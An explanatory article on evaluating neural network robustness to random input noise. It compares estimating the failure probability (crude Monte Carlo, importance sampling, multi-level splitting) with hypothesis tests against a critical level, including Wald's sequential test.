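# Estimation versus Hypothesis Testing in Neural Network Robustness Evaluation

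## The failure probability and the two questions asked about it

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. In use, its inputs are seldom as clean as the ones its developers tested it on, because the sensor that captures them and the software that quantizes and compresses them can each corrupt them a little. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) gives the example of driving at night, when the camera needs a higher ISO setting and the picture gets noisier. Robustness to corruption is the classifier's ability to classify such inputs correctly.

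Evaluators often summarize a network's robustness as a failure probability, p, which is the probability that an input drawn from a stated noise model makes the network violate the property under test. For a classifier, a violation usually means that its answer changes. Some evaluators estimate p, while others choose in advance the largest failure probability they would accept, the critical level p_c, and test whether p exceeds it. Anyone who knew p exactly could compare it with p_c, but evaluators have to infer what they can about p from a finite number of runs of the network, and estimating and testing place quite different requirements on those runs.

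### The failure probability as an integral

The usual definition comes from Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. It starts from a noise model, the probability distribution from which the evaluator draws perturbed inputs. Write π(x) for its density. It also needs a score function s(x), a number computed from the network's output that rises as an input nears misclassification and crosses zero when the network gets the input wrong. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network picks the class with the largest. If c is the class it gives to the clean image and z_j(x) is the logit of class j, then the score is

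s(x) = max over j ≠ c of z_j(x) − z_c(x),

that is, the largest rival output minus the output of the original class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a noisy picture of a 7 gets a logit of 9.1 for "7" and 6.4 for its nearest rival, "1". The score is −2.7 and the answer stands. With 7.0 against 7.3 the score is +0.3, and the network has failed.

The failure probability is the share of the noise model's probability that falls where the score is zero or more:

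p = P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} π(x) dx.

Here X is a random draw from the noise model, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The integral depends only on the sign of the score. Multi-level splitting, which reaches rare failures through a series of more common events, also uses the score's size.

The definition also applies beyond images. Webb and colleagues describe a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second one, where s encodes a rule about the steering decision and a violation means a collision. Later papers use the definition under different names. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) keeps the same score and integral, but calls p "probabilistic vulnerability" and 1 − p "probabilistic robustness". Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call the fraction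 of failing inputs around an image its "adversarial density".

One experiment in the 2023 paper by Tit and colleagues is small enough to follow through. Take a correctly classified image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the input is a point in 784 dimensions. The noise model adds to every pixel an independent random number, uniform between −ε and ε, with ε = 0.15 in one version and 0.18 in another. All the perturbed images then lie in a box with sides of length 2ε, and the density is constant inside it, at 1/(2ε)^784. The integral reduces to a ratio of volumes:

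p = (volume of the part of the box where s(x) ≥ 0) / (2ε)^784.

So p is the fraction of the box that the network gets wrong. Nobody has a formula for the failing region, and checking a grid is infeasible because even two values per pixel would make 2^784, or about 10^236, images. The evaluator can instead sample by drawing 784 uniform numbers, adding them to the pixels, running the network once and checking the sign of the score. That run is one network call, the usual unit for measuring computation.

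A small change in ε can greatly change the noise model. Increasing ε from 0.15 to 0.18 multiplies the volume of the box by 1.2^784, about 10^62, so practically every image drawn under the wider model lies outside the narrower box. A value of p therefore means little unless the noise model is also given.

The failure probability p concerns a single image. Tit and colleagues distinguish this local probability from a global one, taken over a whole distribution of test inputs. The global probability tends to be large because a few fragile images dominate it, and simple sampling estimates it well enough. A local p can be extremely small, which causes most of the difficulty.

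### How this differs from worst-case verification

Worst-case verification aims to determine whether any failing input exists. A classifier passes only if every input within distance ε of the clean input gets the same class. Proving this gives stronger assurance than any sample can, but it takes a lot of computation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) classifies complete verification for the most popular architectures and properties as an NP-complete problem, for which no efficient general algorithm is known, and describes networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge in practice. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, contrasts two questions about adversarial examples, which are inputs perturbed so that the classification changes: whether one exists near the clean input, and what proportion of the neighbourhood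 consists of them.

Worst-case robustness and failure probability can rank classifiers differently. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers, one of which looks better in the worst case because its nearest failing input is further away, yet misclassifies most of the surrounding ball. The difference between adversarial and random perturbations grows with the input dimension d. Tit and colleagues cite a result that an adversarial perturbation just strong enough to cause a misclassification is typically smaller than a random one by a factor of order √d, or roughly 28 for a 784-pixel image. A very small failure probability is therefore reassuring about random noise, but the network can still be vulnerable to an attacker who searches for failing inputs. Webb and colleagues concede that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest failing input may matter more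 than how common such inputs are, and that failing inputs may even lie in a set that has probability zero under the noise model.

### Estimating p and testing it

An evaluator who estimates wants to know what p is and how precisely it is known. The point estimate, written p̂, is a single number given as the value of p. Its precision is commonly measured in two ways. The relative error, |p̂ − p|/p, is the error as a fraction of the true value. Because this error varies from run to run, people usually report its typical size, the standard deviation of p̂ divided by p. An absolute error would be hard to interpret on its own, since being within 0.001 is excellent if p is 0.2 and useless if p is a millionth. The second measure, a confidence interval, is a range computed from the samples by a method that captures the true p in a stated share of repetitions, say 95%. The 95% describes the method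 over many repetitions, since any particular interval either contains p or does not.

An evaluator who tests wants to answer "is p above p_c?", and what comes out is a verdict. The test pits a null hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence overturns it, against an alternative:

H0: p ≥ p_c, and the network should not get a certificate.

H1: p < p_c, and it can have one.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) and *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) set the problem up this way. Both write the null hypothesis with a strict inequality, p > p_c, which makes no practical difference.

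False certification occurs when such a test certifies a network that it should not. The evaluator caps the probability of this error at a chosen rate α, often 0.05 or 0.01. The cap has to hold for every p in the null hypothesis, but it is enough to check p = p_c, where a bad network is hardest to tell from a good one. The opposite error is to refuse a certificate to a network whose failure probability is below p_c. The test's power is the probability that it certifies such a network. Power depends on how far the network's failure probability is below p_c and on how many samples the evaluator draws.

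The null hypothesis is normally the unfavourable one, that p is at least p_c. The probability of wrongly rejecting the null is at most α at any sample size, whereas a small sample can leave the power close to zero. The evaluator therefore chooses as the null the hypothesis that would be worse to reject wrongly, and deploying a fragile network is normally worse than sending a sound one back for more tests. The network then passes only if the evidence against the null is strong enough, so missing evidence counts against it. If the null were instead "p is below p_c", ten clean draws would not contradict it, and an evaluator could pass almost any network by taking only a few draws.

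Mu and Lim illustrate the burden with a small example in which the critical level is 0.01 and 30 draws yield two failures. If p were exactly 0.01, the probability of two or fewer failures would be 0.9967, so the sample gives no reason to certify. Even 30 draws without a failure would have probability 0.99^30, or 0.74, at the same p, so no result from 30 draws could justify certification at the 1% level.

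To certify the network, the evaluator needs the upper end of the confidence interval for p to lie below the critical level p_c, which is 0.01 here. Mu and Lim compare the exact test with an approximate confidence interval that runs from 0.0153 to about 0.19. They reject the null because the lower end exceeds 0.01, but a lower end above p_c is evidence that p is too high.

No test does well when p is close to p_c. The probability of a certificate changes smoothly with p, so if it is at most α at p_c, it can be at most slightly above α just below p_c. Evaluators therefore choose an indifference region, a band of failure probabilities next to p_c where they accept either verdict, and require reliable answers only outside it. Baluta and colleagues include one in their definition of a sound procedure, which uses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error rate δ. The procedure must return "Yes"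 with probability at least 1 − δ when p ≤ θ, and "No" with probability at least 1 − δ when p > θ + η. There is no guarantee when θ < p ≤ θ + η.

Their band lies above the threshold, so a "Yes" is evidence only against failure probabilities above θ + η, which corresponds to p_c. In some of their experiments θ is 0.0001 and η is 0.001, so θ + η is 0.0011, eleven times the nominal threshold.

### Crude Monte Carlo and its two costs

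The simplest way to answer either question is crude Monte Carlo, which draws n independent inputs from the noise model, runs the network on each, and counts the failures, K. The point estimate is then p̂ = K/n.

How good is it? Each draw contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A variable of this kind has mean p and variance p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent copies leaves the mean at p, so the estimate is unbiased, and divides the variance by n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error r:

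r = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

Solving for n gives the cost of an estimate,

n = (1 − p)/(p r²) ≈ 1/(p r²) when p is small.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, arrive at the same expression and call the computation prohibitive for probabilities around 10⁻⁹. A relative error of 10% takes about 10⁸ network calls when p is one in a million and 10¹¹ when p is one in a billion. Equivalently, the expected number of failures, np, has to reach 1/r². A 10% relative error therefore requires about a hundred failures, and each takes 1/p calls on average to find.

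This formula depends on p, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. No fixed number of samples guarantees a given relative error for every network, because p might always be too small for that number. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for networks with binary inputs. No randomized polynomial-time method, including Monte Carlo, can guarantee an estimate of the number of violating inputs to within any chosen relative error unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

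For a test there is a cheaper rule: certify the network only if n draws produce no failure whatever. If p is at or above p_c, the probability of n clean draws is

(1 − p)^n ≤ (1 − p_c)^n ≤ e^(−n p_c).

The evaluator wants this to be no more than α. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1/α)/p_c.

At α = 0.05 the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so about 3,000 failure-free draws rule out a failure probability above one in a thousand, and 3 million rule out one above one in a million. At α = 0.01 the logarithm is about 4.6. Estimating a p of one in a million to within 10% takes 10⁸ calls, far more than the test's 3 million, but the test gives only an upper bound on p. I think most evaluators would agree that it matters more that the test's sample size depends on a threshold they choose, while the sample size for estimation depends on the unknown p.

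 The cost of an estimate depends on p, which nobody knows, while the cost of the test depends on p_c, which the evaluator chooses.

The failure-free rule has low power. With p_c at 0.001 and α at 0.05, a network whose failure probability is half the critical level is certified only 22% of the time. This rises to 74% at a tenth of the critical level and 97% at a hundredth. To certify networks not far below p_c more often, an evaluator must draw more inputs and allow some failures among them, or use a sequential test, which checks the evidence as samples arrive and stops once it is strong enough.

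The same arithmetic applies to an estimate of zero. Webb and colleagues took a small collision-detection network with 500 formally checkable properties, 172 of which have at least one violating input, and ran crude Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples on each. It found no failures for 8 of the properties with the rarest violations, so p̂ was 0 for each. These zeros have a relative error of 100% as point estimates, but they are still good evidence for a test, since 10¹⁰ draws without a failure rule out any p above about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at α = 0.05.

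### Who estimates and who tests

Tit and colleagues explicitly distinguish estimation from hypothesis testing in the related-work section of their 2023 paper. Webb and colleagues treat robustness evaluation as an estimation problem, while Baluta and colleagues (2020) and Tit and colleagues (2021) treat it as a hypothesis test. Baluta and colleagues object to estimation because it takes the same number of samples however far p is from the threshold, and so uses most of them for precision that the verdict does not need.

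Some researchers have worked on both questions. The same three people wrote the 2021 test and the 2023 paper, which follows the estimation approach. Baluta moved in the opposite direction, from a 2019 paper that estimates how many inputs violate a property to a 2020 paper that only decides whether their share is below a threshold. Researchers who estimate the probability also accept that someone will eventually compare it with a limit. The 2023 paper describes its goal as detecting whether the local failure probability is higher than a critical level, and then estimates that probability. Webb and colleagues defend their measure partly by arguing that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below that level.

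## The case for estimating the failure probability

In 2018, Webb and colleagues argued for estimating the failure probability p and against worst-case verification. Papers that test p against a critical level came later, and some of the 2018 premises support a threshold test just as well as an estimate.

### Why a graded measure

Webb and colleagues claim that networks large enough to be useful are rarely perfectly robust. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Training one that never misclassifies a slightly perturbed input is almost certainly infeasible, and even if such a network existed, it would be too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to deploy. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, likewise argue that worst-case definitions of robustness are too strong for practical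 networks to satisfy, and add that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions.

Networks trained to resist attack provide some evidence for this. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) cites a 2018 result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Under attack, networks trained this way were 97% accurate on the training images but only 47% accurate on new ones.

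The next premise is that a yes-or-no verdict does not measure how robust a failing network is. A worst-case verifier stops once it finds one failing input, so a network that fails on one perturbed input in ten gets the same result as a network that fails on one in a billion.

Wang and colleagues show how this can mislead someone choosing between networks. They imagine a network that classifies disease from medical scans, where imperfect equipment adds random noise. Training against the worst case might make the network fully robust on 80% of scans, while noise often causes errors on the other 20%. If noise causes errors half the time on those scans, a figure invented here for illustration, the network misreads 10% of noisy scans overall. A network that withstands 95% of random perturbations misreads only 5%, even if far fewer of its scans are robust in the worst case.

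The remaining premise is that most applications have some acceptable level of risk. On its own, this is an argument for a test. It favours an estimate only because the acceptable level differs between applications, and the evaluator may not know every user's limit. A reader can compare an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with a limit of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶, whereas a certificate at 10⁻³ does not help a reader whose limit is 10⁻⁶. This advantage mostly disappears if there is a single user with an agreed limit.

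The measure that Webb and colleagues chose misses consistent errors. It compares the network's output on a noisy image with its output on the clean one, so a network that gives the same wrong answer every time has a failure probability of zero. Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2018 paper, later fixed this by comparing the output with the true label and averaging over a whole test distribution. They often found that a single noisy copy of each image was enough to estimate that average.

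### Importance sampling as an alternative

Crude Monte Carlo needs impractically many samples to give a useful estimate of a very small p. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem as a new application of rare-event simulation, which has long been used in queueing, insurance and structural reliability. One standard method is importance sampling, in which the evaluator draws inputs from a different density q(x), under which failures are common, and gives each failure the weight π(x)/q(x) to correct for the change of density. The average weight over all draws, counting non-failures as zero, is an unbiased estimate of p as long as q(x) is positive throughout the failing region.

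The difficulty is choosing q. Bai and colleagues describe a failing region with two separate parts, where q is centred on one. A draw that lands in the other can carry an enormous weight, making the relative error very large. To avoid this, they find the most probable failing point in each part by mixed integer programming, an optimization method that here relies on the network being piecewise linear. They also assume that the noise is Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. Webb and colleagues wanted to avoid assumptions about the architecture, and they rejected importance sampling because it works poorly with high-dimensional inputs. They instead used multi-level splitting, which only requires sampling from the noise model, comparing its density at two inputs and computing the score.

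### Adaptive multi-level splitting, step by step

Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, trace the idea to the 1950s, when researchers used it to study particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules. It rests on the fact that an input cannot reach a high score without also passing every lower one. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. Then

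p = P(s(X) ≥ L₁) × P(s(X) ≥ L₂ | s(X) ≥ L₁) × … × P(s(X) ≥ 0 | s(X) ≥ L_{K−1}).

The bar means "given that". If the levels are close enough together, each factor is a fairly large probability, so a modest sample can estimate it however small the product is.

Nobody knows in advance where the levels should go, because nobody knows how the scores are distributed. The adaptive version places them as it runs. The user chooses the number of particles N, a fraction ρ to keep in each round and a number of moves M. The running estimate starts at 1, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

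1. Draw N inputs, the particles, from the noise model and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores and set the next level at the score that the top fraction ρ of the particles reach. If that score is above zero, set the level at zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of particles at or above the level. If the level is zero, stop, and report the running estimate as p̂.
4. Discard the particles below the level, and restore the number to N by copying survivors chosen at random.
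5. Move each particle M times by a rule that never lets it fall below the level, then go back to step 2.

The moves are necessary because copies contain no new information. With ρ = 0.1, each survivor appears about ten times after step 4, so without the moves, the next round's ten thousand inputs would only repeat the same thousand. The next round needs a varied sample from the noise model restricted to inputs that score at least L, the current level.

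Metropolis–Hastings moves supply one, at least approximately. From the current input x, the algorithm proposes a nearby input x′, for example by adding a small random number to every pixel. It accepts the proposal with probability

A = min{1, [π(x′) · 1{s(x′) ≥ L} · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)]},

where g(x′ | x) is the density for proposing x′ from x. If it rejects the proposal, the particle stays at x.

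For uniform noise in a box, the formula simplifies. The density π is the same everywhere in the box, and a symmetric proposal is as likely to go from x to x′ as back again, so these terms cancel. The algorithm therefore accepts x′ only if it lies in the box and its score is at least L. Suppose L is −4.0 and a particle has a score of −3.2. The algorithm would accept a proposal in the box with a score of −3.7, even though it is further from failure, but would reject one with a score of −4.3. The particles therefore move around the permitted region rather than climbing towards misclassification. If they are already spread evenly over the region, they stay that way, because a move between any two permitted points is equally likely in either direction.

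Checking a proposal's score requires running the network, and these checks account for nearly all the computation. Short moves are usually accepted but leave a copy close to where it started, while long moves are mostly rejected. Webb and colleagues adjust the move length as the algorithm runs, aiming for an acceptance rate of about 23%. They also move every particle, including the original survivors, to keep correlations from building up over many levels.

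### A worked example

This example uses p = 3 × 10⁻⁵, ρ = 0.1 and N = 10,000. The levels below are invented, and the counts are those an ideal run would give.

| Round | Level | Particles at or above it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.1 | 1,000 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | −4.0 | 1,000 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | −2.3 | 1,000 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | −0.9 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the first round the algorithm has only 10,000 ordinary noisy images, and 74% of such batches would contain no failure. By the fifth round, its particles are a sample from the 0.01% of noisy images that score −0.9 or more, and 30% of these particles fail. The thousandth-highest score is now positive, so the level is set to zero, the failure threshold, and the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁵.

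Any failure probability has this form, p = r × ρⁿ, where n is a whole number and r is between ρ and 1. Because n grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, estimating rarer failures takes little extra work. A failure probability 100,000 times smaller, 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, would need five more rounds.

Cérou and Guyader prove that, with many particles, choosing the levels adaptively gives the estimate the same variance as fixing them in advance at the best places. The crude Monte Carlo formula then applies to each factor separately, so a factor p adds (1 − p)/p to N times the squared relative error. The four factors of 0.1 add 0.9/0.1 = 9 each, and the final factor of 0.3 adds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, for a total of 38.3. Dividing by N = 10,000 and taking the square root gives a relative error of about 6%.

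That figure assumes the moves produce independent particles at each level. Any remaining dependence adds to the error. With M = 1,000, the four rounds of moves take about 40 million network calls, while crude Monte Carlo could reach the same precision with about 9 million. With these settings, splitting saves calls only for rarer failures.

Imperfect moves can also bias the estimate. Bréhier and colleagues prove that splitting is unbiased if it can sample exactly from the inputs above each level, however many particles it discards per round. Metropolis–Hastings moves sample exactly only in the limit of infinitely many steps, and with too few steps the estimate tends to be too low.

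The choice of ρ affects this bias. In theory a larger ρ reduces the variance, and Cérou and Guyader mention 3/4 as a typical value. With that value, the example above would take 36 levels and a final partial one. Webb and colleagues found that high values biased their estimates, and settled on 0.1, which discards 90% of the particles at each level. Tit and colleagues went to the other extreme in their 2021 test, using a variant that replaces one particle at a time.

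### What an output of zero means

If a network has no failing inputs under the noise model, no particle ever reaches a score of zero, so the levels keep rising and the algorithm as described never stops. Webb and colleagues therefore added a floor, P_min. Every factor in the running estimate is at most 1, so the estimate can't increase. Once it drops below P_min, the final value must also be below P_min, so the algorithm stops and returns zero.

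In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set P_min at exp(−250), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. With ρ = 0.1, a run passes this floor at its 109th level. An output of zero thus means "below P_min". They call a property with this output "probably-unsatisfiable". In verification, a property is "unsatisfiable" if no input violates it.

This is already a threshold decision, with P_min as the critical level p_c and an estimate of zero as a pass. But it lacks α, the cap on the probability of false certification. The guarantee that comes with the floor applies to the estimate in a particular run, and nothing limits how often a run will return zero for a network whose p is above P_min. Baluta and colleagues make this objection when they contrast the 2018 method with their own, which lets the user set the confidence level. Tit and colleagues add that the 2018 method cannot distinguish a failure probability of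 exactly zero from one too small to estimate.

This is more serious because the possible error favours the network. A test with the null hypothesis p ≥ p_c withholds the certificate when evidence is lacking, whereas under the floor, a run whose particles move too slowly to find the failing region returns a failure probability of zero. This happened when Tit and colleagues applied the 2018 code to ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The code returned zero even with many particles and many moves, while their own estimators gave positive values.

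A positive output is much safer to interpret. At least one particle must have reached a score of zero or more, so a failing input exists, and the evaluator can run the network on it again to check. The size of the estimate may still be wrong.

### The 2018 experiments

Webb and colleagues first tried the method on the 500 properties of the collision-detection network, which uses six inputs to classify whether two cars' trajectories collide. With 10,000 particles, 1,000 moves per level and ρ = 0.1, splitting found failing inputs for all 172 properties that have them, including the 8 that crude Monte Carlo missed. Where failures were common enough for crude Monte Carlo to measure, the two methods agreed closely, and the splitting estimates hardly varied over 30 runs.

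Both methods also returned zero for the other 328 properties, but this is not evidence of accuracy, because even a badly tuned sampler would return zero when no failing input exists. The result on the 172 properties is informative, although Webb and colleagues justified their settings with tests on the same properties. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, and a crude Monte Carlo run took about 3 minutes. For the more common failures, this comparison overstates splitting's speed advantage, because crude Monte Carlo used its full 10¹⁰ samples when far fewer would have been enough.

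They then ran the algorithm on ten test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding uniform noise from boxes of several sizes around each image. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. The estimates fell smoothly as the noise shrank. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values and needed more moves for comparable accuracy.

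The largest network in the study was a DenseNet with about 2 million parameters, which classified images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Memory limits allowed only 300 particles. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for a crude Monte Carlo estimate from 5 million samples, and the two methods again gave results that agreed.

This agreement can be checked only where crude Monte Carlo is accurate. Five million samples can measure p to within 10% only if p is at least about 2 × 10⁻⁵. For the smaller image networks, crude Monte Carlo used 5 billion samples, which lowers the limit to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below these values, the evidence for the splitting estimates is that they stabilized as the number of moves increased. This is encouraging but weaker than agreement with an unbiased method, and evaluators would most want to use splitting at these low probabilities.

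The robust-training study is the best argument for a graded measure. Webb and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then trained it for another 100 with a method by Wong and Kolter that minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss within a box around each image. They increased the half-width of the box, ε, from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 of these epochs. At intervals they estimated the failure probability, p, for 50 test images at noise sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, partly to see whether training against small perturbations also helps against larger ones.

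At a noise level of 0.1, the network was already mostly robust before the special training began. The training improved robustness at 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to reduce robustness after about 20 epochs. Results also varied widely between images, and one image was still not robust at 0.1 when training ended.

A worst-case verdict could easily hide the decline at 0.3. If an image has a failing input nearby both before and after, the verdict is "not robust" both times, even if failures have become rarer or a thousand times more common. A test at a fixed p_c would detect the change only for images whose failure probability crossed p_c. The finding comes from one small network and 50 images, so it is weak evidence about robust training in general, but it is enough to show that p can reveal a change that a verdict misses.

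Wong and Kolter's method can also certify individual images, which allowed a comparison with splitting on the share of images found robust. Its certificates are conservative, so the share it certifies is a lower bound on the share that is truly robust. The share for which splitting returns zero should be an upper bound, since it includes any image whose p is positive but below the floor. Certificates were available only at 0.1 and from epoch 32 onward, because the calculation otherwise ran out of memory.

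### Later work on estimation

These results show what was possible in 2018. In 2023 Tit and colleagues used the network's gradients to guide the moves, which let them estimate failure probabilities for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *SCARCE* (2026) applies the idea of nested events to language models. It describes a method for estimating the probability of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, across a realistic population of users.

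Some verifiers now work with probabilities too. *BaB-prob* (2025) presents a verifier that checks whether a network keeps its answer under Gaussian noise with at least a stated probability, which is 95% in most of the paper's experiments. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network behaves safely. The complaint about uninformative verdicts still holds for worst-case verifiers, but sampling is no longer the only way to get a graded answer.

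### Deliberate adversaries

The concession that Webb and colleagues make about deliberate adversaries also applies to the floor, P_min, because splitting may miss failures in a region whose probability is below it.

Such a region can be easy to find. Suppose a network failed whenever noise made every one of an MNIST image's 784 pixels brighter. If each pixel is independently equally likely to become brighter or darker, the probability of this is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, far below even exp(−250). An attacker could cause the failure just by brightening the whole image, but even a perfectly accurate estimate of its probability would fall below the floor and be reported as zero.

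They reply that many practical situations are different. It may be unrealistic to expect no failing inputs near a given image, the network may be too large to verify, or failures may arise by chance. Only the last reason answers the objection. The first two explain why a worst-case guarantee may be unattainable, but they do not make p a good measure of the danger from an attacker. Wang and colleagues are more careful on this point and present their version as a complement to worst-case measures rather than a replacement.

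Baluta and colleagues point out that failure probability matters even against an adversary when the defence is randomized smoothing, which runs a base network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. An attacker who finds one input that fools the base network gains little, because the defence depends on how the network classifies the noisy copies as a group. Of two base networks, the better choice is therefore the one that misclassifies fewer of those copies, even if its nearest failing input is closer to the original.

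## The case for testing against a critical level

Suppose an evaluator will certify a network only if it fails on about 10% of noisy inputs or fewer, and the first 100 draws from the noise model produce 30 failures. If the failure probability p were 0.101, the chance of 30 or more failures would be below one in a million. The evaluator can stop sampling and refuse the certificate, even though 100 draws are far too few to tell whether p is 0.25 or 0.35.

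Baluta and colleagues build their case for testing on examples like this. Someone who estimates p has to choose a precision, and the precision fixes the number of samples. Their baseline estimates p closely enough to separate the threshold θ from θ + η, where η is the tolerance. It relies on a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that the observed share of failures strays a given distance from p. Since p could be anything up to 1, the baseline needs

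N = (12/η²) ln(1/δ)

samples, where δ is the error rate. With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is over 55 million. Neither θ nor p appears in the formula. If θ is 0.1, a network that fails on 30% of its inputs costs as much to assess as one that fails on 10.05%, although only the 10.05% network is a close call.

Each sample can also take a long time to compute. PixelDP, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages over several runs, takes 3 to 42 times as long per input as an ordinary network.

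Switching from an estimate to a test saves samples in easy cases only if the evaluator lets the results determine when to stop. A test whose sample size is fixed in advance still draws the same number of inputs whatever p is. To tell 0.1 from 0.101 with a 1% risk of each kind of error, it needs nearly 2 million draws, even for the network that fails 30% of the time.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

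Abraham Wald devised the standard method in the 1940s for industrial quality control. The evaluator chooses an acceptable failure probability, p_a, and the critical level, p_c. The range between them is the indifference region. In the example above, p_a = θ = 0.1 and p_c = θ + η = 0.101.

After each draw, the evaluator compares how probable the result is under the two values. A failure is 0.101/0.1 = 1.01 times as probable under p_c as under p_a, so it counts slightly against the network. A correct answer is 0.899/0.9 = 0.9989 times as probable, so it counts very slightly in the network's favour. The draws are independent, so these ratios multiply, and it is easier to add their logarithms. After n draws with K failures, the running log-likelihood ratio is

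Λ = K ln(p_c/p_a) + (n − K) ln((1 − p_c)/(1 − p_a)).

In the example, each failure adds 0.00995 to Λ and each correct answer subtracts 0.00111. Sampling continues until Λ reaches one of two bounds:

certify if Λ ≤ ln(α/(1 − β)),

refuse if Λ ≥ ln((1 − α)/β).

Here α is the allowed rate of false certification, and β is the allowed probability of refusing a network whose failure probability is exactly p_a. With both at 1%, the bounds are ±ln 99, or about ±4.6.

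The bounds work because any sequence of results that ends in a certificate is at least 99 times as probable under p_a as under p_c. Summed over all such sequences, the probability of a certificate at p_c is at most 1/99 of the probability at p_a, so it cannot exceed 1.01%. This is slightly above the intended 1%, and evaluators usually ignore the difference.

The argument does not depend on the number of draws, so the evaluator can check Λ after every one. Ordinary tests do not allow this, because repeating a 1% test after each draw and stopping at the first pass gives a bad network many chances to pass by luck, which raises the true error rate well above 1%. Confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid after every sample, also avoid this problem.

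To find the expected sample size, divide the average value of Λ at the end of a run by its average change per draw. If the true failure probability is p, the average change is

p ln(p_c/p_a) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p_c)/(1 − p_a)).

At p = 0.3 this is 0.3 × 0.00995 − 0.7 × 0.00111, or about 0.0022. Practically every run ends at the upper bound, so the expected number of draws is 4.595/0.002207, or about 2,100. The same calculation for other values of p gives:

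| True failure probability | Average number of draws | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,100 | certify |
| 0.05 | 8,200 | certify |
| 0.1 | 815,000 | certify |
| 0.1005 | 1.9 million | either |
| 0.101 | 813,000 | refuse |
| 0.15 | 8,400 | refuse |
| 0.3 | 2,100 | refuse |

Even at p = 0.1 and p = 0.101, where the decision is hard, the average number of samples is less than half that of the fixed-size test. Midway between these values the saving almost disappears, and a single run can last much longer than the average because the procedure has no limit on length.

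Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates has a smaller expected sample size when p equals p_a or p_c. The theorem does not cover other values of p, and for some of them Wald's test is quite wasteful. Here it needs about 4,100 draws for a network that never fails, while the failure-free rule needs 46 to rule out p ≥ 0.101 at the same 1% error rate. Wald's test needs so many because 0.1 and 0.101 are so close that each draw changes Λ very little. A test of 0.101 against 0.3 would refuse the 30% network after about 30 draws on average, but the evaluator would have to know roughly where p was to choose that pair.

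### Wald's test on networks and agents

Pham, Li and Sun (2020), in *SOCRATES*, were among the first to apply Wald's test to neural networks. Their software platform accepts several types of network in a common format and checks properties such as robustness and fairness. One of its engines runs Wald's test, and Pham and colleagues knew of no other tool that used this kind of statistical checking on neural networks. They chose the test because it needs only random inputs and the network's outputs, so it works for any network and property the platform can express.

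One test involved a small network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The property tested was that the network should never choose one particular label for a certain range of inputs. The test used failure probabilities of 0.045 and 0.055, with both error rates set at 5%. The engine accepted the network after 300 samples, in less than a second.

Pham and colleagues take this to mean that the property holds with probability at least 0.955. The test supports a slightly weaker conclusion. A network with a failure probability of 0.055, the bad value, would pass about 5% of the time, so acceptance is evidence against failure probabilities of 0.055 or more. They also point out that accepting the network does not prove that failures are absent. Their optimization engine, which searches for violations instead of sampling, found a violation in under a second. The sampler had probably already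 drawn one too, because a run with no violations would have stopped after 280 samples, and a run with one would have stopped after 300.

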